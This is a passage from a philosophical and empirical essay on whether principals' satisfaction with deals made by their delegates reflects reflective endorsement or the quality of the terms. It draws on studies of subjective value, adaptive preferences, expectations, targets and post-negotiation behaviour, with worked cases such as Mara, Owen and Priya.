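Two more principals help show how reflective endorsement and satisfaction can differ. Owen and his sister have inherited their mother's house, and his half is worth $150,000. He tells his delegate to settle without going to court. The delegate agrees to let his sister keep the house, where her children are growing up, and pay him $130,000 over three years. A court case would have cost him about $15,000 and probably won him his full half. He is angry with his sister and feels that he gave in. Yet after a month's thought he concludes that he would not have wanted her children to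 move, and that the delegate was right to sign.

Priya is a nurse whose father is ill. She tells her delegate to find her a six-month contract within an hour of his home, but it commits her to two years in a town four hours away. She marries a colleague there and they have a daughter. She is very glad she took the job, but she also thinks the delegate had no right to accept it.

| | Mara | Owen | Priya |
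|---|---|---|---|
| Is pleased | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is only putting up with the deal | No | No, though he may seem to be | No |
| Judges the terms good | Yes, as far as she knows | No | No |
| Endorses the deal on reflection | Open until she learns of the $3,000 | Yes | No |

Mara's case is a smaller version of the businessman's. Sumner would leave it up to her whether to feel cheated when she learns about the $3,000, and an observer can't tell whether she will feel that way until she reacts.

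Owen's case shows that a principal can endorse a deal without being satisfied with it. Money does not explain his endorsement, because going to court would have left him about $5,000 better off, even after legal costs. He might give very low scores on most of the SVI's 16 questions. He might answer 7 to the one that asks whether he acted on his principles, but changing a single answer from 2 to 7 raises the overall average by only about 0.3. Sumner's requirements do not explain his endorsement either, because they specify when satisfaction has authority, and Owen is not satisfied.

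### Glad of it, and still wrong to have signed

Priya's case is harder because her satisfaction is informed and autonomous, as Sumner requires. She knows everything relevant about the job, and nobody indoctrinated her into loving her daughter. If such satisfaction were enough for endorsement, she would endorse the deal.

Elizabeth Harman explains why gladness like Priya's can mislead. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), she examines a familiar way of deciding what to do. She was once torn between working on a paper and going to a film, realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, not feeling happy.

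The same reasoning gives absurd advice elsewhere. A fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby can predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it, but she should still wait. We can't explain the bad advice by calling her later gladness a mistake, because Harman thinks it reasonable for a mother to prefer that her child exists, even if she accepts that her life would have gone better had she waited.

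Harman traces the error to a false principle that sounds right. According to this principle, someone should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later have a reasonable preference for it, and that she will be no worse informed and no worse a judge by then. A similar rule for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter does not change. But what people can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love, and that does change. The girl does not yet love the child, so the preference that would be reasonable later is not reasonable when she has to choose.

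Priya's gladness is therefore reasonable, but it does not show that the delegate chose well. If the delegate had found her a job near her father, she might have met someone else, had a different child and been just as glad. An observer who knew she would be glad either way could learn nothing about the delegate from her gladness.

In *The View from Here*, Wallace (2013) makes the stronger claim that loving a person or a project commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for its existence. He calls this the affirmation dynamic. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks we can be "unable to regret actions of ours that were unjustifiable at the time". On this view, Priya cannot consistently love her daughter and wish the contract away. Love may not commit people to so much, since a mother might adore her child and still regret leaving a sick parent. The dispute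 makes little difference to judging a delegate, because endorsement concerns the act, and Harman and Wallace agree that someone can affirm what happened while believing that the act behind it was unjustified.

That is why the definition is about whether it *was* right to make the deal. The definition also raises the question of whether the principal should use the values she had when the delegate committed her or those she has now. Petersen makes a similar objection to Sumner. A person may judge the same period of her life at forty and again at sixty, fully informed both times, and reach opposite verdicts because her values have changed. Sumner does not say which verdict has authority.

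Using only the values Mara held at signing would be too strict. If she finds out from this commission that she hates revising her work, that was probably true all along, and she should be able to take it into account. A reasonable compromise is to count what principals learn through a deal but not attachments the deal created. Some cases will fall between the two. Harman describes someone who joins the army reserves, becomes tougher and more respectful of authority, and comes to value both changes. He may have discovered what he already cared about, or the army may have changed it.

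Most of what delegates negotiate is minor, such as the purchase of a second-hand bicycle. People don't reorganise their lives around such purchases, so being glad of the deal usually indicates that it was a good one. Gladness is much less reliable evidence for jobs, leases and business partnerships, because the principal may live with the consequences long enough to become attached to them.

### Wanting less because less is on offer

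Attachment can make people glad of a deal after it is done, but their preferences may also change long before it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, Jon Elster argued that people often adjust what they want to what they can get. They do this without noticing, unlike people who deliberately decide to want less.

Suppose that for ten years every publisher has demanded three rounds of revisions at no extra charge. Mara used to resent this but no longer does. When she reads the new contract, she considers the clause and approves of it. She already knows all the facts about the deal, so more information would not change her mind. If her approval is suspect, it is because of how her standards were formed, which Sumner's autonomy requirement is meant to address. However, his examples involve indoctrination and exploitation,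 whereas nobody oppresses Elster's fox, who simply can't reach the grapes. A narrow reading of Sumner's requirement would therefore not rule out Mara's adapted standards.

Elster's argument needs a limit, because everyone's wishes respond to what is possible. An illustrator who held out for $50,000 a picture would be less realistic than Mara, but no freer. If every adapted preference were disqualified, hardly anybody could endorse anything. Developers might also feel entitled to overrule principals who seem too easily pleased, which seems at odds with respecting their values. A better test is whether the principal would still approve if the options improved. If publishers began to offer contracts with one round as often as three, and Mara found that she minded the extra rounds after all, her earlier approval was sour grapes. If she still didn't mind them, her approval was her own view.

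### The case for trusting the feeling

So far we have used reflection as the standard for checking feelings, but some psychologists have evidence that thinking about one's preferences can make them worse.

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), 43 female undergraduates at the University of Virginia each looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, which had been popular in an earlier test, and three showed humorous pictures, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". The researchers randomly assigned the students to write either about why they liked or disliked each poster or about their choice of degree and career plans. All the students then rated the posters. Afterwards the experimenter, as if it were an afterthought, let each student privately choose one to take home.

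Twenty of the 21 students who had not analysed their reasons took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. An experimenter reached 40 of the 43 students by telephone an average of 25 days later. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a scale combining these answers, with an average of zero, students who had analysed their reasons scored −.26 and the others .26. Those who had analysed their reasons had liked their posters at least as much as the others when they chose them, so their disappointment came later.

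In the researchers' view, people often can't say why they like something, so they list whatever is easy to put into words. The students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but only slightly more for liking the paintings than for disliking them. The researchers think the students then adopted the attitude their reasons implied, and that their usual taste returned once the poster was on the wall and they stopped analysing it. An earlier paper, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), compared students' preferences with expert opinion in two studies. In one, 49 students rated strawberry jams, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts.

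The poster study is more relevant because it tests choices against the students' own later satisfaction rather than somebody else's taste. It is small, however. Students who analysed their reasons and still chose a painting were also less satisfied than those who chose one without the analysis (−.10 compared with .23), which fits the explanation poorly because the analysis had apparently not led them to a worse choice. Wilson and colleagues warn against reading much into such comparisons, since the students had sorted themselves into these groups.

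A defender of feelings can apply the finding to Mara. If someone tells her about the $3,000 and asks for her considered view, she will probably talk about the $600 because, unlike the editor's goodwill, it is a number. She may talk herself into resenting a deal that suited her. Perhaps she weighed goodwill properly in her first reaction without being able to explain how.

The experiment found that analysis lowered later satisfaction, but a defender of reflection can reply that this counts against analysis only if later satisfaction is the right standard, which is the point in dispute. Wilson and colleagues also deny that they are attacking reflection in general. In their view, dwelling on a feeling without trying to explain it does not disrupt it in the same way, and analysis should do little harm where the plausible reasons are the real ones, as with a can opener. A fee and a deadline resemble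 a can opener in this respect, while an editor's goodwill is more like the Monet. The harm also appeared mainly among students who had taken few art courses, though the difference from other students was not statistically reliable. An experienced illustrator judging a commission may be in a better position than a student judging a print.

I think these replies defend reflection as a standard, but not every method of asking for it. A principal who has ten minutes to justify her verdict in writing is in much the same position as the students. Reflective endorsement does not require her to give reasons. She meets the definition if she lives with the deal for a while and still endorses it.

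A more radical objection is that there may be no verdict to find. Many psychologists hold that people construct preferences when someone asks for them. In a classic 1971 study, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Mara might likewise pick $2,200 with one round of revisions when asked which contract she would rather have, but put a higher value on $2,400 with three rounds when asked what each contract is worth to her in dollars.

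This doesn't much help someone who trusts feelings, because people also construct their answers to survey questions. And a defender of endorsement doesn't have to claim that Mara has a verdict before she is asked. A judge has no verdict before hearing the case either, and some ways of reaching one are better than others. But this reply works only if careful thought leads Mara to roughly the same answer however the question is framed. If she endorses the deal when asked about the editor but rejects it when asked about the money, and more thought doesn't settle it, then there is no fact about whether she endorses it, and no survey score can be a proxy for her answer.

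## What subjective value predicts about later behaviour

Whether or not Mara has a settled verdict on her deal, she may take the publisher's next commission or stop answering its emails. A questionnaire that predicted her choice would be useful even if nobody could say exactly what it measured. Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure forecasts later outcomes that matter. A measure can have it without construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, insurers forecast accidents fairly well from drivers' ages, although age does not measure how well anybody drives.

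A forecast is more convincing when the later outcome requires the person to give something up, rather than just answer another survey. It should also predict better than the information people already have, which after a negotiation is usually the terms. Researchers have therefore compared how well subjective and objective value predict what negotiators do later.

### Choosing a teammate

Curhan and colleagues ran such a test in their original research with the 104 MIT students who had filled in the SVI straight after negotiating over recycling equipment. Weeks later, near the end of the course, each student rated three people they had negotiated against in class as possible teammates for an exercise in which teams bargained against each other. The instructor used the ratings to form the teams, and grades depended only on results in the class exercises, so a student who gave a poor teammate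 a high rating out of politeness risked a lower grade. The students also answered five questions about whether they wanted professional contact with each person, for example as a business partner.

The researchers analysed the answers by regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome while holding the others constant. The table gives standardised coefficients, so a coefficient of .42 means that students whose subjective value was one standard deviation higher gave ratings .42 standard deviations higher on average.

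| | Wanted as a teammate | Wanted as a professional contact |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own subjective value | .42 | .55 |
| Student's own points | .05 | −.18 |
| Counterpart's subjective value | −.19 | −.02 |
| Counterpart's points | .11 | .05 |
| *Share of variation explained* | *15%* | *30%* |
| *Number of students* | *94* | *93* |

Only the coefficients for the student's own subjective value are statistically significant by the usual standard. With 94 students, the margin of error on each teammate coefficient is roughly .2 either way, so the link with subjective value is clear, but a modest link with points is also possible. Subjective value still predicts the ratings imprecisely. If .42 were a simple correlation, the student with the higher subjective value in a randomly chosen pair would give the higher rating about 64 per cent of the time.

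The comparison somewhat favoured subjective value over points as a predictor of whom students wanted to work with. Part of the SVI is about the other person and the prospect of working together again, while a student's own points contain almost no information about what the other person is like. The regression used one overall score for subjective value, so it does not show whether feelings about the terms or about oneself would have predicted anything on their own. Students' answers on the day suggest that those feelings matter less. Their willingness to negotiate with the same partner again correlated at .71 with the relationship part and .68 with the process part, compared with .55 for the outcome part and .31 for the self part.

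Two other results in the table come close to significance, though either could be due to chance. Students were somewhat less keen to team up with counterparts who had felt good about the negotiation, and Curhan and colleagues speculate that these counterparts may have gloated. Students who had won more points were somewhat less interested in staying in touch, perhaps because they thought less of someone they had beaten.

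### A year into the job

Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, looked at how employees felt about the negotiations over their job offers and surveyed their attitudes to their jobs one year later. Employees with higher subjective value were more satisfied with their pay and jobs, and had less intention of leaving. The economic outcomes they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these attitudes, which the researchers call surprising.

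It would be a mistake to conclude that pay doesn't matter. Even in a sample of 100 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −.2 and .2. Salaries also vary much less among people starting similar jobs than among workers in general, and this hides the effect of pay. Suppose that salary correlates with satisfaction at r in the whole workforce, and that the standard deviation of salaries among the people surveyed is a fraction u of the standard deviation in the workforce. If nothing else differs, the correlation in the survey will be

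ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r at .30 and u at one third, the result is about .10, which would not be statistically distinguishable from zero in a survey of 100 people. Bargaining itself adds little variation to starting salaries. *Determinants and Consequences of Salary Negotiations by Male and Female MBA Graduates* (1991) reports that negotiating raised them by 4.3 per cent for men and 2.7 per cent for women. Feelings about the same negotiations can range over the whole scale from 1 to 7, so they are more likely to correlate with later behaviour.

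Some evidence, however, points the other way. In a 2017 survey of business-school alumni described in GMAC's *B-School Grads Are Successfully Negotiating Their Starting Salaries*, people who had tried to negotiate their salary and failed tended to be less satisfied with their jobs. But failing to get a raise is unpleasant and also leaves people with less money, so this does not separate the effect of money from the effect of feelings. Seniority may also explain part of the difference. Among graduates of the class of 2016 who negotiated, 83 per cent of those taking senior positions succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of those taking entry-level ones, and senior people may like their jobs more for other reasons.

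The positive finding has other possible explanations, since the same employees reported their own opinions in both surveys. The most obvious is that a company that treats applicants considerately probably treats its staff considerately too. An applicant's feelings about the negotiation would then reflect how the company treats people, and would predict her satisfaction a year later even if they had no influence on it. They would still be useful for forecasting, but a company might not reduce resignations by training its recruiters to be charming, because the charm would not change how managers behave afterwards.

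In a survey described in Vanderbilt University's *On the Wrong Foot*, MBAs who felt that their job negotiations had been unjust reported a stronger desire to leave their companies, even after the researchers controlled for satisfaction with the deal and impressions of the company's general personnel practices. The result therefore cannot simply come from feelings about the terms. It supports the finding of Curhan and colleagues on the fairness of the process, which is where the two questionnaires overlap. But impressions of personnel practices are an imperfect guide to how good an employer is, so the quality of the employer could still explain part of the result.

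A cheerful temperament could also link subjective value to job satisfaction, because a cheerful person may rate both the negotiation and the job highly. In the MIT study, none of the six personality traits correlated with the overall SVI score at more than .14. A trait that correlated at .14 with subjective value and at .5 with job satisfaction would by itself create a correlation of only .07 between the two. But the MIT students bargained with randomly assigned partners, and Curhan and colleagues accept that elsewhere personality might influence which negotiations people enter and how well these go. Job applicants choose where to apply, so temperament is harder to rule out for them. A passing good mood is less of a worry, because it is unlikely to last the year between the two ratings.

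According to Vanderbilt University, earlier research found that the intention to leave predicts actual exits. But not everyone who intends to leave does so, which makes subjective value a weaker predictor of exits than of the intention. If subjective value correlated at −.3 with the intention to leave, and the intention at .4 with leaving, subjective value would correlate at only −.12 with leaving unless it also affected exits in some other way.

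### A second deal with the same person

In a two-round study, Curhan and colleagues (2010) found that negotiators who reported higher subjective value after the first round scored better in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterpart. Because the second-round results were scores and not opinions, a tendency to give high ratings to everything can't explain this finding. Negotiators with higher subjective value also had a stronger desire to negotiate with the same counterpart again, whereas economic results were not associated with that desire.

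The joint result is more interesting because a negotiator can raise her own score just by taking more from the other side, but the two can raise their total only by finding better terms. Suppose Mara negotiates a second commission with the publisher in person. A round of revisions costs her $100 and is worth $40 to the publisher, while delivering the pictures a week sooner costs her $50 and is worth $200 to the publisher. If she delivers a week earlier in return for one fewer round, she gains $50 and the publisher gains $160. They can find this trade only if they tell each other what they care about, and rapport from the first commission may encourage them to do so.

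Skill could explain these results if skilled negotiators both feel good and score well, whatever happened in the first round. The researchers controlled for the economic results of that round, which removes some of the effect of skill, although a single score is a rough measure of it. Skill is also not a very promising explanation because the MIT students' points were barely related to their overall SVI scores (a correlation of .12). Another possibility is that some pairs got on. People who like each other will enjoy the first round and share information in the second, and the enjoyment itself may have no effect. To rule this out, researchers would have to change how people feel about the first round without changing whom they meet, for example by telling a randomly chosen group that they had done unusually well.

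*The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences* draws the stronger conclusion from this research that feelings during and after negotiations "have objective consequences", so negotiators should care about them. That is a causal claim, and the two-round result is some of the better evidence for it. The teammate ratings and the job survey support using feelings to predict later outcomes, but they are much weaker evidence that the feelings cause those outcomes.

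### A second deal with someone new

Many people, such as purchasing managers, negotiate with one party after another, as Mara would if she saw three publishers in a day. Becker and Curhan (2018), in *The Dark Side of Subjective Value in Sequential Negotiations*, predicted that good feelings after one negotiation would do harm in the next. They tested this in one laboratory study and one field study, both described in MIT Sloan's *Why Trump's pride in his negotiating ability may be backfiring* (2017). In the laboratory, undergraduate business students played a buyer or a seller four times in a row, each time with a different person. In the field, employees of an American transport company bargained with fuel suppliers for lower rates as part of their normal work. In both studies, negotiators who felt better after one negotiation tended to get worse terms in the next.

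The researchers' explanation is pride. In MIT News' *When negotiating, pride goeth before destruction*, Curhan points out that someone who does well can credit an easy counterpart or her own talent. If she credits her talent, she feels proud, and she may then prepare less for the next meeting, underestimate the new counterpart and make careless mistakes. Psychologists call this pride "incidental" because it comes from an event unrelated to the new counterpart.

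The evidence that pride explains the pattern is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself. Becker and Curhan tested whether pride mediated the effect, meaning whether good feelings went with more pride and more pride with worse terms next time. Pride fully mediated the effect among the employees but only partly among the students. According to MIT Sloan, it explained the effect for male students but not for female students. The researchers had also expected anger to play a part, presumably because someone who leaves a bad negotiation angry might push harder in the next one, but neither study supported this.

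MIT Sloan adds that people who did less well often rebounded in their next deal. These rebounds are weak evidence that pride affects results, because luck affects every negotiation and an unlucky round will usually be followed by a better one. But luck should make one round a poor predictor of the next, and would not by itself make people who felt good do worse than people who felt bad. (If researchers compared each person's results with her own average over a few rounds, some of the negative link would be arithmetic, since a round above that average means the others must average below it.) MIT News reports that employees at the transport company who went home after an apparent victory showed no ill effects the next day. This favours a psychological explanation, because a night's sleep would calm someone's pride but would not change her luck.

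These results don't contradict the two-round study, because what carries over from one deal to the next depends on whether the counterpart is the same. If Mara negotiates with the same editor again, both bring goodwill and what they have learned about each other, and the editor's good feelings help as well as her own. A new client has no reason to trust her and owes her nothing. She brings only her own state of mind from the last negotiation, and if she is too proud, that may be a disadvantage. Pride might also do some damage with a returning counterpart, but the benefits of rapport could outweigh it.

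I find this reconciliation plausible, but it rests on comparing separate studies, which may differ in more than who the second counterpart was. A stronger test would put people through the same first negotiation, then randomly assign half to negotiate again with the same person and half with a stranger. Until someone runs that test, I would read a high score as a good sign for Mara's next deal with the same publisher and a slightly bad one if she is seeing another client that afternoon.

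### Doing the work

The publisher gets most of the value of Mara's contract after she signs it, when she draws the pictures. She could deliver her best work or the least the contract allows. In *Getting to less*, Hart and Schweitzer looked at negotiation studies published in five journals between 2013 and 2018 and found that 49 per cent involved services. They write that even the studies set in a service or employment relationship had not considered how the negotiation might affect behaviour after the agreement.

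They ran six studies of their own. In one, 211 participants at an American university played an employee and chatted online with an "employer" who worked for the researchers. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to bargain over a wage or to receive a fixed offer of 250 points, worth $5. In the bargaining, the employer first offered 150 points and went no higher than 250. Participants then had up to seven minutes to count the letter e in strings of letters, and could stop whenever they liked. Their pay did not depend on this work, but they believed that the employer earned more for every string they got right.

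Those who had bargained completed an average of 24.7 strings correctly, compared with 34.2 for the others. In a second study, 162 participants wrote three short essays instead of counting. Those who had bargained wrote an average of 96 words, compared with 133 for the others, although the essays were about equally readable. In both studies, bargaining cut output by a little over a quarter.

Hart and Schweitzer randomly assigned participants to bargain or not, so their results support a causal claim better than any of the survey results do. But they tested the effect of bargaining, not the effect of feeling bad about it. Part of the effect might come from meeting an employer who first tried to pay 150 points, which only the bargaining group experienced. Hart and Schweitzer later had participants make the first offer, and they report that negotiating can harm performance across the six studies.

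They think that bargaining makes people see the other side as an opponent, which reduces their motivation. Participants who had bargained reported more conflict with the employer. In the counting study, allowing for perceived conflict reduced the estimated effect of bargaining from about 8.6 strings to 5.0, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. But participants answered the questions about conflict after the work, so someone who had stopped early might have called the employer a competitor to justify stopping.

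In two of the later studies, Hart and Schweitzer also measured subjective value, trust and power as possible explanations for how bargaining affects effort. Perceived conflict was the factor most strongly associated with performance. This suggests that the overall SVI score is not the best available predictor of how hard people will work, but the comparison is imperfect because they adapted their conflict scale partly from the work that introduced the SVI.

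People may slack off less in real jobs than in the laboratory. These participants lost nothing by stopping early and would never meet the employer again, whereas Mara's next commission depends on the pictures. A professional may do good work even for a client she resents, because the work affects her reputation.

People can fail to honour a deal by abandoning it as well as by doing the job badly. Hart and Schweitzer cite two studies in which people were more likely to abandon an accepted deal for a competing offer if their counterparts had shown anger. This comes closer to showing that an unpleasant negotiation leads people to break agreements, although the researchers varied the counterpart's behaviour, not the negotiator's satisfaction. Mediated settlements are a good place to look for a direct link between satisfaction and compliance, since courts and mediation centres can record whether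 each side paid what it promised and could ask both sides beforehand how they felt about the terms.

### Returning, staying and cooperating

The studies give the most support to forecasts about continuing relationships. People with higher subjective value are more willing to deal with the same counterpart again, and they cooperate more effectively in a second negotiation. After a job negotiation, they are also less likely to intend to leave the job. These findings are useful to Mara, who wants to be hired again. But she most needs to forecast whether the publisher will come back, and the publisher's feelings matter more for that than hers do.

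Even here, much of the evidence concerns wishes and intentions. The teammate ratings had real consequences, but the students were rating three names the instructor gave them, which is different from seeking out an old counterpart among many possible ones. Curhan also co-wrote the teammate study, the job-offer study, the two-round study and the work on pride, so the findings depend heavily on one research circle. Many of the participants were business students. In the original paper, Curhan and colleagues ask whether subjective value would still predict better than objective value when negotiators have more at stake personally, and the job-offer study answers this only for attitudes.

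None of these studies tracked whether people later resigned, demanded new terms or sued the other side. They also didn't test whether the predictions still hold after people learn bad news about their deal. If Mara learned a month later that the publisher would have paid $3,000, her original score might no longer be much help in predicting whether she would go back.

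## Why satisfaction can depart from the quality of the terms

Many things besides news about the publisher's limit could change how Mara feels about the same $2,400. She might hear what a friend charges, remember the fee she had hoped for, or notice how quickly the publisher said yes. When researchers varied such things while keeping the terms of a deal the same, satisfaction rose or fell. In some experiments, the negotiators with better terms were less satisfied.

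Whether these results count against satisfaction as evidence of endorsement depends on whether the principal would stand by her feeling if she knew what caused it. If Mara is unhappy because she has learned the going rate, she has noticed something about the deal that she would also consider on reflection, whereas a friend's exaggeration of his fees could make her unhappy without her noticing any such thing.

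### The fee Mara expected

Oliver, Balakrishnan and Barry (1994), in *Outcome Satisfaction in Negotiation*, tested whether people judge a deal by comparing it with what they expected. The Program on Negotiation's *Managing Expectations in Negotiations* illustrates their finding with two buyers who each pay $30,000 for the same model of car. The buyer who expected to pay $31,000 is pleased, and the one who expected to pay $29,000 is not.

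A toy model shows what this could do to Mara's answer on a scale from 1 to 7:

satisfaction = 4 + (fee − expected fee) / 200

Mara's score rises or falls by one point for every $200 the fee is above or below what she expected. At $2,400, she scores 6 if she expected $2,000 and 2 if she expected $2,800. If she expected $2,800, a fee of $2,600 would score only 3, so she would look much less happy with it than with $2,400 when she expected $2,000.

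A defender of satisfaction can reply that expectations often contain real knowledge of the market. The model can allow for this if we split the gap in two:

satisfaction = 4 + (fee − going rate) / 200 + (going rate − expected fee) / 200

The first fraction compares the fee with the going rate, and the second measures Mara's error about that rate, if she made one. Suppose the going rate is $2,500. The fee then lowers her satisfaction by half a point whatever she expected. Expecting $2,000 adds 2.5 points and expecting $2,800 subtracts 1.5, solely because she misjudged the market. If she knows the going rate, the second fraction is zero and her satisfaction tracks how her fee compares with the market. Her satisfaction would then be a better guide to the delegate's work than the fee alone, since $2,400 might be an excellent fee for a beginner and a poor one for a famous illustrator.

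In *The Impact of Minimum Goals and Aspirations on Judgments of Success*, Thompson (1995) ran a controlled test of something close to this. Psychology students imagined selling a boat or a house in one experiment (206 students) and another property in a different one (203 students), then rated how successful they felt from 1 to 7. Everyone who sold the same thing got the same price, but Thompson varied the lowest price they would accept and the highest they could hope for. The table also gives how far the price lay between these two figures, measured from the lowest.

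| Sale | Least acceptable | Most hoped for | Price | Position in the range | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | $50,000 | $250,000 | $175,000 | 63% | 5.22 |
| Boat | $100,000 | $250,000 | $175,000 | 50% | 4.30 |
| Boat | $150,000 | $250,000 | $175,000 | 25% | 3.41 |
| House | $150,000 | $250,000 | $225,000 | 75% | 6.02 |
| House | $150,000 | $300,000 | $225,000 | 50% | 4.88 |
| House | $150,000 | $350,000 | $225,000 | 38% | 4.41 |
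| Property | $10,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 | 50% | 4.58 |
| Property | $20,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | 50% | 4.80 |
| Property | $30,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | 50% | 5.10 |

Thompson concludes that feelings of success do not correspond to objective outcomes. The boat and house results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the same price was a better deal for some sellers than for others. The house sellers had researched the market, so $225,000 was a less impressive price when houses like theirs might fetch $350,000. Similarly, a seller who would have accepted $50,000 for the boat gained more from the sale than one whose limit was $150,000. In both sales the ratings track where the price fell in the range, which is close to the share of the surplus that an economist might calculate.

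The other property is harder to explain this way. The price was always halfway along the range, yet the students who felt most successful had gained only $10,000 over their minimum, while those who felt least successful had gained $30,000. Thompson infers that people care more about coming close to their highest hopes than about beating their minimum. But the ratings differed by only about half a point, and nobody had money at stake.

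Expectations also have less influence in real bargaining than the toy model implies. In one of the five studies in *What Makes Negotiators Happy* (Novemsky and Schweitzer, 2004), business students predicted the price of a used truck and then haggled over it in pairs. With the agreed price held constant, buyers who beat their prediction by one standard deviation more were about .30 standard deviations more satisfied, while the effect for sellers was .02, or practically zero. Price and expectations together explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in buyers' satisfaction and 6 per cent in sellers'.

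On reflection, Mara would probably consider her disappointment justified if it came from knowing what such work usually pays, but not if it came from a friend's boast. An observer can't tell from a single satisfaction score which of these caused it.

### The fee she wanted

A negotiator's target is the result she would ideally like, which may be well above what she expects. *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations* (Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler, 2002) compared negotiators who focused on their targets with others who focused on their walk-away points. Those who focused on their targets got better terms but were less satisfied with them. In the last of the three experiments, reminding some of these negotiators of their lower limit after the negotiation, when the terms were already settled, raised their satisfaction. A working-paper version, *Disconnecting Outcomes and Evaluations*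 (Galinsky, Mussweiler and Husted Medvec, 2002), specifies that the reminder came before the satisfaction questions.

People with high hopes get better terms because they ask for more. When Thompson had 190 students name a final price for the property in the table, those hoping for up to $70,000 asked for an average of $42,167, compared with $40,205 among those hoping for up to $50,000. The first group asked for more even though its minimum was much lower.

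We can adapt the toy model by replacing the expected fee with whichever figure Mara has in mind. Suppose her target is $3,000 and her limit, the lowest fee she would accept, is $2,000. If she thinks about her target and gets $2,600, her score is 2. If she thinks about her limit and gets $2,200, her score is 5, although she is $400 worse off. Reminding her of her limit just before she answers would raise her score for the $2,600 deal from 2 to 7, with no change to the contract.

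She already knew both figures before the reminder, and a feeling that depends so heavily on which one someone has just mentioned is not yet a settled view. If she considered both figures together, she would have reason to give her target less weight if no publisher was ever likely to pay it, and to remain disappointed if the fee was achievable and the delegate never asked for it.

Mara has better reason to keep the comparison with her limit, because it measures how much the deal improved on her alternative. The Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation research you can use* describes an experiment by Schaerer and colleagues in which reminding people of their limit instead made those with a strong alternative less satisfied than a reminder of their target or no reminder did. If Mara had a firm offer of $2,500 from another client, a fee of $2,600 would be only $100 better than her alternative,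 and her cooler reaction would be sensible.

### A quick yes

People can also be less satisfied because they got what they asked for too easily. Kray and Gelfand (2009), in *Relief versus Regret*, describe an earlier experiment by Galinsky, Seiden, Kim and Medvec. Participants read about a rug shop owner who asked a customer to make an offer. In one version the owner accepted it immediately, and in the other the two sides exchanged several offers first. The final price was the same, but participants were significantly less satisfied when the owner accepted immediately. The explanation was that they thought more about how they could have done better. Novemsky and Schweitzer add that the same research found this dissatisfaction even among negotiators who had earned more than those whose counterparts did not accept immediately.

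But the disappointed customer has learned something about the other side's limit. Suppose Mara's delegate asks for $2,400, and the publisher's limit is equally likely to be $2,400 or $3,000. If publishers with the higher limit accept at once 80 per cent of the time, and those with the lower limit only 20 per cent of the time, an immediate yes raises the probability of the higher limit from 50 to 80 per cent. The fee is still $2,400, but Mara now has reason to think the delegate could have got more.

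On reflection, Mara would probably still accept that inference. It is a good reason to ask for more next time, and Kray and Gelfand report that people who thought of more ways to improve their result also spent longer preparing for their next negotiation. It is a weaker reason to disown the contract, because the delegate could not have known how the publisher would respond before it made the offer, though Mara might still fault the delegate for opening so low. She should also be wary of feeling satisfied because she had to work for a fee, since that satisfaction would be unfounded if the publisher had haggled only for show.

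Immediate acceptance can also please people who wanted something else from the negotiation. Kray and Gelfand had 34 students imagine negotiating a salary of $50,000, which the employer either accepted immediately or agreed to after 20 minutes of offers and counteroffers. On a scale from 1 to 7, women's relief averaged 5.33 after the immediate acceptance and 4.00 after the haggling. Men's averaged 4.22 and 5.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These averages are rough because each group had so few students, and relief is not quite the same as satisfaction.

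In a second experiment, however, 89 women gave their relationship with an employer more weight than winning or looking competent, by 7.42 to 6.67 out of 9. That may explain the relief, since a quick agreement avoids a quarrel. The researchers found no such difference between men and women when the scenario made clear that employers value tough bargaining. If Mara feels relieved because a quick agreement protects her chance of another commission, she is reacting to something she asked for, and she could well still feel relieved after thinking it over.

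Resistance from the other side can make people less satisfied with a deal. In research that included an online negotiation among 212 people, Lipp found that a more aggressive counteroffer lowered subjective value for both negotiators. People may take such a counteroffer as a sign that there was little more to win, but it is also unpleasant to receive.

### The editor's pleasure

In a 1995 study by Thompson, Valley and Kramer, participants negotiated and then learned that their opponent was happy, disappointed or neither. They felt less successful when the opponent was happy than when the opponent was disappointed, regardless of how well they had actually done.

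When two people negotiate only over price, it is reasonable to guess that one side's satisfaction means the other got a worse deal, since every dollar one saves comes from the other. The guess is poor when they can trade one term for another. If a publisher gets its pictures a week early in exchange for one fewer round of revisions, both the publisher and the illustrator, Mara, may be delighted. Satisfaction also depends on expectations. If the publisher's editor had expected to pay $2,800, she would be pleased with $2,400 even if that was the most the publisher could pay, and her pleasure would reflect her forecast more than any loss to Mara.

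Mara has a particular reason to discard this feeling, because she told her delegate to keep the publisher happy, and her concessions were partly meant to achieve that. When she hears that the editor is delighted, she might first think she charged too little, but on reflection she would count the news in the delegate's favour. She might still wonder whether she could have won the same goodwill while conceding less.

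Feeling successful also seems to depend on who the opponent is. In a second experiment, people who faced a disappointed opponent felt successful if the opponent belonged to another group, but not if the opponent belonged to their own. Mara may come to see an editor she works with for years as on her side, and the editor's pleasure might then not make her less satisfied with the deal.

The researchers called the feeling of success "bittersweet" because the people who felt successful also saw themselves as less honest, sincere, generous and fair. On the SVI, this would tend to raise the outcome score and lower the self score, so the overall average might hardly change. A principal who reflected on the deal would have to decide how much each reaction matters to her.

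### What another illustrator got

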